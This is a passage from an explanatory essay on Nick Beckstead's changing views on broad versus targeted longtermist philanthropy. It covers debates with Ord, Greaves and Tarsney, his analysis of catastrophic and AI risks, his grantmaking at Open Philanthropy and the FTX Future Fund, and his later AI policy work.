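- how good their motives are

To illustrate how one of these might work, Muehlhauser suggested that curing iodine deficiency in India might produce thousands more first-rate thinkers two generations later, who might help humanity through a dangerous century. He thought this unlikely. Beckstead added that the outcome sometimes depends on a few people, such as heads of state or those who ran the Manhattan Project, but it is often hard to know in advance who they will be. This uncertainty is a reason to improve people's abilities widely, but it also makes the work expensive, because most of the people it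 reaches will never have that kind of influence.

Some of the five are safer to promote than others. Better motives are less likely to backfire than better tools or greater intelligence, which help people with bad aims as well as good ones. Beckstead wanted researchers to study how civilization had coped with unprecedented challenges and which kinds of effort had helped. Such a study would provide much better evidence than stories about the year 1500, because it would include the efforts that failed.

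### New risks and crowded causes

According to the EA Forum page, Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), has two replies to the historical argument. The first is that the past may be a poor guide, because most of today's existential risk comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. Targeted work on those technologies should therefore achieve much more than similar efforts could have in earlier centuries.

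Ord's reply is a strong answer to the examples from 1500 and 1800. Branwen's Englishman had no nuclear weapons to control and no means of deflecting an asteroid, which helps explain why targeted work would have failed. But the reply applies best to dangers that people can already see. Nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, so someone planning in 1930 to reduce the risks of the next few decades could easily have missed the most important one. Broad work keeps an advantage against dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

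Ord's second reply is that, because broad work already receives tens of thousands of times as much funding as targeted work, even people who disagree about their merits should favour putting additional resources into targeted work. Suppose that every doubling of spending on a cause does the same amount of good. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to current spending. If broad work receives 20,000 times as much, an extra dollar does more good there only if doubling all broad spending would do more than 20,000 times as much good as doubling all targeted spending. This is possible, since doubling the world's spending on education and science would be an enormous change, but it is a demanding condition.

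The ratio is an average, however, and "broad work" covers many activities. Governments spend huge sums on primary schooling, while long-range forecasting receives very little funding. Ord's point counts heavily against giving more to the kinds of broad work that are already popular, but much less against funding the neglected kinds, which a careful donor would look for.

### Growth, values and institutions

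Greaves and Tarsney assess several of these options one by one. They distinguish between minimal and expansive longtermism. On the minimal view, philanthropists, some policymakers and talented people choosing careers should direct significantly more resources to existential risks from technology. The expansive view claims first that there is a very wide variety of ways to greatly improve the far future, and second that effects on the far future determine which option is best in nearly every decision people make. It holds that this would remain true for decades even if people devoted more than half of the world's economic output to such work. Greaves and Tarsney think that the standard argument for longtermism supports only the minimal view. Beckstead's hope that better parenting or politics would create many small trajectory changes depends on at least the first claim of the expansive view.

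They are unconvinced that faster economic growth would make every future generation better off, mainly because it may only bring humanity sooner to a level it would have reached anyway. Space settlement may be an exception, since the number of galaxies humanity could ever reach is falling every year.

Greaves and Tarsney find values and institutions harder to judge, and describe themselves as very uncertain. Democracy and totalitarian surveillance might each be able to last indefinitely once established, in which case promoting democracy now could have enormous long-term benefits. But people have been trying to influence values and institutions for thousands of years, in hundreds of competing directions. Unlike with extinction, there is also no clear mechanism that would make an improvement last.

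Greaves and Tarsney are more positive about indirect ways of reducing existential risk. Better education could produce voters who demand sensible policies on pandemics and nuclear weapons, and more scientists and officials able to carry them out. Better forecasting could reveal dangers earlier. One example is a proposal to bring every country's health systems up to the minimum standards of the International Health Regulations, which more than half of countries did not meet. Greaves and Tarsney are persuaded that, on most estimates of the risk of extinction from a pandemic, this would save more lives per dollar than distributing bed nets, even if reducing that risk were its only benefit. Governments and large donors already support many such aims, so extra money may achieve little for some of them, but forecasting and health systems in poor countries are still underfunded.

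Overall, they find that most of the options with a fairly robust case reduce existential risk from technology, and that there are many ways to do this. Their assessment therefore favours broad work most clearly when it has a fairly definite purpose. For example, a health system that can detect any new disease is useful even if nobody can forecast which disease will come, and it is easy to say how it would help.

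Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, are more optimistic about institutions. They argue that longtermism may be easier to defend as a way of judging institutions than as a way of judging single actions or policies, partly because institutions have such large and lasting effects. This is a good reason to consider the far future when designing a constitution or a parliament. It is less useful to a donor, who still has to find an action that would improve an institution and make the improvement last.

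Because there is so little evidence about lasting effects, conclusions depend heavily on starting assumptions. Greaves and Tarsney suggest that it may be reasonable to start by assuming that any given choice has an extremely small effect on humanity's long-term prospects, and to revise that assumption only slightly when the evidence is weak. They also note MacAskill's point that the case against working on values and institutions relies on equally subjective probabilities. Someone who starts from the cautious assumption will have to discount both attempts to improve values or politics permanently and targeted plans with many untested steps.

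## Why did Beckstead's grantmaking concentrate on AI and biological risks?

In May 2013, Beckstead leaned towards broad work because he thought people could rarely predict which specific events would shape the far future. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of very advanced AI, replied under Beckstead's post that AI was an exception. He called machine superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, a "uniquely foreseeable" source of lasting trajectory change. He thought its arrival was largely inevitable, so he concluded that nearly all of people's influence on the far future must come from influencing how it develops.

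Even if Muehlhauser was right, it doesn't follow that people should work on AI directly, because a better-educated or more peaceful world might also handle AI better. Someone once told Muehlhauser that donations to the Against Malaria Foundation would do more for the development of superintelligence, through their ripple effects, than research on AI risk. He found this implausible but admitted that nobody had a good understanding of ripple effects or of how his own institute's research would affect the world. His argument still weakens the lesson of the telephone story, because people who expect superintelligence can at least try to prepare for it, unlike someone dreaming of telephones in 1500.

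In a 2014 comment, Beckstead suggested classing AI with long-term technological and cultural lock-in rather than with global catastrophes. This makes AI a possible exception to his earlier view that few trajectory changes short of extinction look important in advance. If AI could lock in a civilization's values or institutions for a very long time, people could foresee at least one such change.

### Advice to a philanthropist

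Beckstead didn't move straight from this argument to funding AI research. In November 2013 he published advice to an anonymous philanthropist with Carl Shulman, a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead and Shulman recommended judging causes mainly by their very long-run consequences, and named five to investigate first:

- immigration reform, which would let workers from poor countries produce more in rich ones
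- philanthropic infrastructure, such as charity evaluators and career advice
- better methods of forecasting
- global catastrophic risks
- meta-research, which tries to make science more reliable and easier for outsiders to use

Only the work on catastrophic risks was clearly targeted. The other four would make people better at dealing with whatever challenges came up. Beckstead and Shulman thought that a long-run view should favour some kinds of broad work over others, with more weight on forecasting and getting scientific knowledge to policymakers, and less on raising incomes or improving health in the short term. They also wanted the first grants to be experiments, made mostly to learn which causes deserved more funding.

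They argued for work on catastrophic risks because it had an unusually clear connection with the far future and very little funding. Excluding climate change, this work received about 0.1% of foundation spending. Cari Tuna, co-founder of the foundation Good Ventures, said that its joint project with GiveWell was already investigating four of the five causes. That project became Open Philanthropy, where Beckstead went to work the following year.

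Beckstead still saw a strong case for broad work in 2014. That year he published an email exchange, *Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead, and Eliezer Yudkowsky* (Beckstead, 2014). Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, said that caring about a 1% improvement in the whole future seemed to favour broad empowerment, including malaria nets. Beckstead agreed that emphasizing trajectory changes is a reason to give broad empowerment more weight relative to avoiding doomsday. Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, asked how malaria nets would make the *long-term* future 1% better. Karnofsky suggested that a slightly better world might handle a major technological transition slightly better, but said he hadn't thought about it much.

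In a talk at Oxford that July, Beckstead criticized two simpler priorities, maximizing economic growth and preventing extreme catastrophes. He later explained in an interview that he expects progress to follow an S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off, so faster growth mostly brings the same plateau sooner. It matters much more which plateau civilization reaches. The second priority leaves out lasting changes that kill nobody, such as locking in bad values.

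### Catastrophes that leave survivors

In *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Beckstead (2015) argues that, leaving AI aside, events that kill hundreds of millions of people ("level 1") pose a total threat to humanity's long-run potential roughly comparable to that from events that kill everyone ("level 2"). People who care most about the far future often concentrate on extinction because they assume humanity would recover from anything less, an assumption Beckstead disputes.

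The long-run risk from a smaller catastrophe is the probability that it happens multiplied by the probability that civilization never fully recovers. Suppose a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions is 100 times as likely as one that kills everyone. If civilization has a 1% chance of never fully recovering from the smaller pandemic, the two threaten its long-run potential about equally. Beckstead gives no such figures, but he thinks level 1 events, such as the smaller pandemic, are much more likely than extinction for nearly every risk he knows of. He guesses that civilization would be significantly more likely than not to recover from such an event.

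Recovery might fail in several ways. A catastrophe that mainly struck the few places with strong scientific institutions could halt progress for decades, leaving a weakened humanity exposed to another disaster. An authoritarian government could take power and use later technology to make its rule permanent. Survivors might also develop AI in a more violent world, with less care for safety.

Beckstead compares humanity to someone looking after a sapling with almost no experience of trees. This person couldn't be sure that cutting off 40% of its branches wouldn't affect its later growth. Historians and economists disagree about what caused the Industrial Revolution, so nobody knows how much damage the conditions for progress could withstand.

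The Black Death is a somewhat encouraging precedent. By the estimates Beckstead cites, it killed between 17% and 45% of the world's population, yet Europe later became far richer. He replies that the plague came before the period of rapid progress and so had less chance to disrupt it. That's fair, but it only shows that the plague is weak evidence of resilience. In the example above, the argument still holds only if the chance of permanent damage is about 1% or more, and not knowing what causes progress doesn't show that the chance is that high.

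The essay gives someone concerned with the far future a stronger reason to fund ordinary pandemic preparedness. Faster vaccines and better disease surveillance would be valuable even if no pandemic could kill everyone. AI is different because Beckstead thinks it may be about as likely to cause extinction as a lesser catastrophe. A comment under Beckstead and Shulman's post described a survey of participants at a 2008 Oxford conference that fits this pattern. In the median estimates, AI was more likely than nuclear war or engineered pandemics to cause extinction this century, but less likely than either to kill at least a billion people.

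### Would faster AI progress be safer?

In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) used the same survey to ask whether speeding up AI would raise or lower the total risk of extinction. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe. But if safe AI could protect people from other dangers, getting it sooner would also reduce the time they are exposed to those dangers.

The median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. Beckstead spreads the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100, which gives about 0.16 points a year. He assumes that safe advanced AI would make these other risks negligible, so developing it a year earlier would remove about 0.16 points of risk. The risk from AI would have to rise from 5% to about 5.16%, a relative increase of 3.29%, to cancel that gain.

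Suppose, he says, that 20 more years of safety research would halve the risk from AI. Losing one of those years would add an average of 0.125 points of risk, which is less than 0.16, so faster progress would be safer overall. But if 10 years of research were enough, losing one would add 0.25 points, and faster progress would be more dangerous. The answer changes at about 15 years, and nobody knows whether halving the risk would take more or less time than that.

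The result also depends on how large the risk from AI is compared with everything else:

| Risk from AI divided by all other risks | Rise in AI risk that cancels the gain from one year's speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.76% |
| 0.36 (the survey's figures) | 3.29% |
| 1 | 1.18% |
| 10 | 0.12% |

Someone who thinks AI is by far the greatest danger should therefore worry about even a slight loss of preparation time.

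Beckstead lists many weaknesses in the model. He has little confidence in the survey's estimates, and the participants were probably unusually worried about catastrophes. Risks from new technologies won't be spread evenly over the century. For example, if advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and a dangerous technology in 2060, developing AI sooner would not reduce the danger from that technology. Safe AI might not remove the threat from nuclear weapons. The model also leaves out every outcome except extinction, and it doesn't account for which country or company develops advanced AI first.

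He concludes that the net effect is unclear. Safety research is easier to defend than work that speeds up technology in general, because it lowers the risk whether AI arrives early or late, as long as it works and doesn't bring dangerous AI much closer.

### Grants and reasons at Open Philanthropy

Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, in 2014. In October 2017 Wiblin (2017), in *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction*, asked him about his work there. Beckstead was spending most of his time on grants for biology and for the effective altruism community, including people in it who worked on existential risk. The largest bets in the science programme so far were:

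- Target Malaria, which was developing gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population) to eliminate malaria
- Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based alternatives to meat
- Ed Boyden's laboratory at MIT, for better ways of imaging the brain

None of these was aimed at AI or engineered pandemics, so his grantmaking came to concentrate on catastrophic risks gradually. Beckstead also managed grants in machine learning for AI safety. He had taken on his wider role in catastrophic risks by the *Nick Beckstead fireside chat 2020* (2020).

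In the 2017 interview, Beckstead said that Open Philanthropy had ranked catastrophic risks by how likely they were to derail civilization, how little attention they received, and how much anyone could do about them. AI and biological risks ranked highest. He thought they were among the most likely to derail civilization, and that no other foundation spent as much on either. He accepted that it was harder to tell whether this work was succeeding than with malaria or asteroid detection.

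Beckstead wanted research on how to keep AI systems pursuing their designers' intentions, and on how governments and companies could prevent one group from using AI to gain too much power. The second subject particularly lacked good people. On pandemics, he wanted faster ways to immunize populations, drugs that work against many viruses, and cheap, rapid diagnosis.

When Wiblin asked about his shift towards targeted work, Beckstead said it wasn't clear his focus had changed much, since his thesis and his research at Oxford were already fairly targeted. But he had become "more and more in favor of the targeted end", partly because his views on AI had held up through years of argument. He had once suspected that better-informed people had an unspoken reason for thinking AI less important than it seemed, but he never heard one.

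His other main reason was that broad work is more popular. For example, every company that wants to succeed promotes growth in some way. He also said that someone who thinks nobody can plan for technologies more than five or ten years away should prefer broad work, while someone who thinks people can reasonably anticipate some dangers has more reason to target them. He had moved towards the second view.

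Beckstead still thought faster growth was probably good, and agreed with Wiblin that better values were fairly reliably good, but he was much less sure which broad projects were best. He found the case for preventing a major catastrophe "a lot more robust and straightforward".

In EA Global's *Nick Beckstead Fireside Chat* (2018), Beckstead indicated that he and other effective altruists should have spent more on reducing risks from AI earlier. Faster progress in AI had made the risks more tangible, but he thought the case for spending more was sufficient before then. He suggested that they had held back partly because the work seemed so strange. Asked whether reducing poverty might be the best way to help the far future, he guessed that its long-term effects were positive but doubted that it was the best option.

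He added that, by his calculations, some AI and biosecurity work was about as cheap per expected life saved as the best ways of helping people in general. If so, a funder wouldn't need to accept his thesis to support this work. But expected lives saved depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much a grant reduces the danger, and both are hard to estimate. In 2017 he had said he couldn't yet count most of his own grants as successes or failures.

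### Did he change his mind, or his job?

His employer's interests explain some of the pattern. When Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy, people there already found catastrophic risks interesting for several reasons, so the organisation wasn't simply putting his thesis into practice. An early post on the Coefficient Giving blog calls these risks promising, but argues that even placing the highest value on the far future doesn't make preventing catastrophes the clear priority, and defends funding more tangible work. Another early post, Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, describes the organisation's exploration of the field.

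Open Philanthropy also funded broad work. Beckstead himself led the creation of its scientific research and effective altruism programmes. Its focus areas included scientific research, and it listed forecasting under global catastrophic risks, alongside AI and biosecurity. His move to catastrophic risks was therefore partly a division of labour, and doesn't show that the organisation had rejected broad work.

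But his later choices suggest that his own views mattered too. In a talk published in June 2021, he set out a "balanced" longtermism, with reducing existential risk as the key issue of our time, strict opposition to doing evil in the name of the far future, and heavy but not the most extreme demands on the present generation. That November he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and ran its Future Fund. The fund's areas of interest included AI and biological risks, but also economic growth, relations between great powers, and institutions that help people reason well. He and the rest of the team resigned in November 2022, when FTX collapsed.

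The Future Fund is the clearest evidence that Beckstead hadn't given up on broad work. He ran this new fund, and its list of interests included both broad and targeted work. But a large fund has reason to try many things, and a list of interests doesn't show where the next dollar would do the most good.

After the collapse, Beckstead worked as policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, then co-founded the Secure AI Project, where he is chief executive. The group develops and promotes policies to reduce severe harm from AI. It was one of three sponsors of SB 53, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that later became law, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The California State Senate said the bill would make large AI companies disclose their safety plans and risk evaluations, report critical incidents within 15 days, and protect employees who reveal serious dangers.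 During California's 2026 race for governor, the Tom Steyer campaign's *Secure AI Project Endorses Tom Steyer for Governor* quoted Beckstead praising the candidate's support for mandatory safety testing and minimum safety standards.

A change of mind about how well people can foresee the dangers of AI, together with the lack of funding Beckstead had pointed out since 2013, fits the record best. His former job can't explain the focus, because nobody assigned him this work. Available opportunities also mattered, because grants need people who can use them, and by 2017 he could name specific projects and jobs. His experience and contacts in AI safety would also have made it easier to stay in the field, so his career is only weak evidence that targeted work is better in general.

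SB 53 is also an example of targeted work that doesn't rely on detailed predictions. The law is about AI, but legislators can require companies to report dangerous incidents without knowing which ones will happen. Beckstead's tentative support for broad work is based on a similar principle.

### When might AI arrive?

People who expect advanced AI soon have less reason to favour broad work that takes decades to have an effect. If advanced AI arrives within ten years, children who start school at five in 2026 will be no older than fifteen when it does. Better primary schools could do little to help people manage its arrival, though they might still help afterwards. In 2018 Beckstead urged effective altruists to prepare for the possibility of transformative AI within 15 or 20 years. He mentioned a software developer who had found a job at OpenAI after a couple of months of training, a much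 faster route to influence than reforming a school system.

The size of this effect depends on the odds. Suppose a broad programme takes 20 years to help, and there is an 80% chance that AI will have settled the important questions by then. If the programme has no value in that case, its expected value falls to a fifth, but a programme that had looked ten times as good as the targeted alternative would still look twice as good. Ord's estimate of the difference in funding between broad and targeted work could matter much more.

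Short timelines may also make targeted work more effective. In his essay on catastrophes, Beckstead argued that preparing for advanced AI decades ahead is very hard, because people can't tell what work will be needed or what others will leave undone. He expected much of the preparation to become easier as the technology approached. He thought the quality of the people and institutions in charge mattered regardless, which is a reason for some broad work if it can improve them in time.

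Some broad improvements can happen quickly. Legislators can pass a law within a year, and current officials can learn to make better forecasts. At EA Global, Wiblin asked whether improving decision-making was too indirect. Beckstead replied that people could apply the methods of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, directly to questions about AI and biosecurity.
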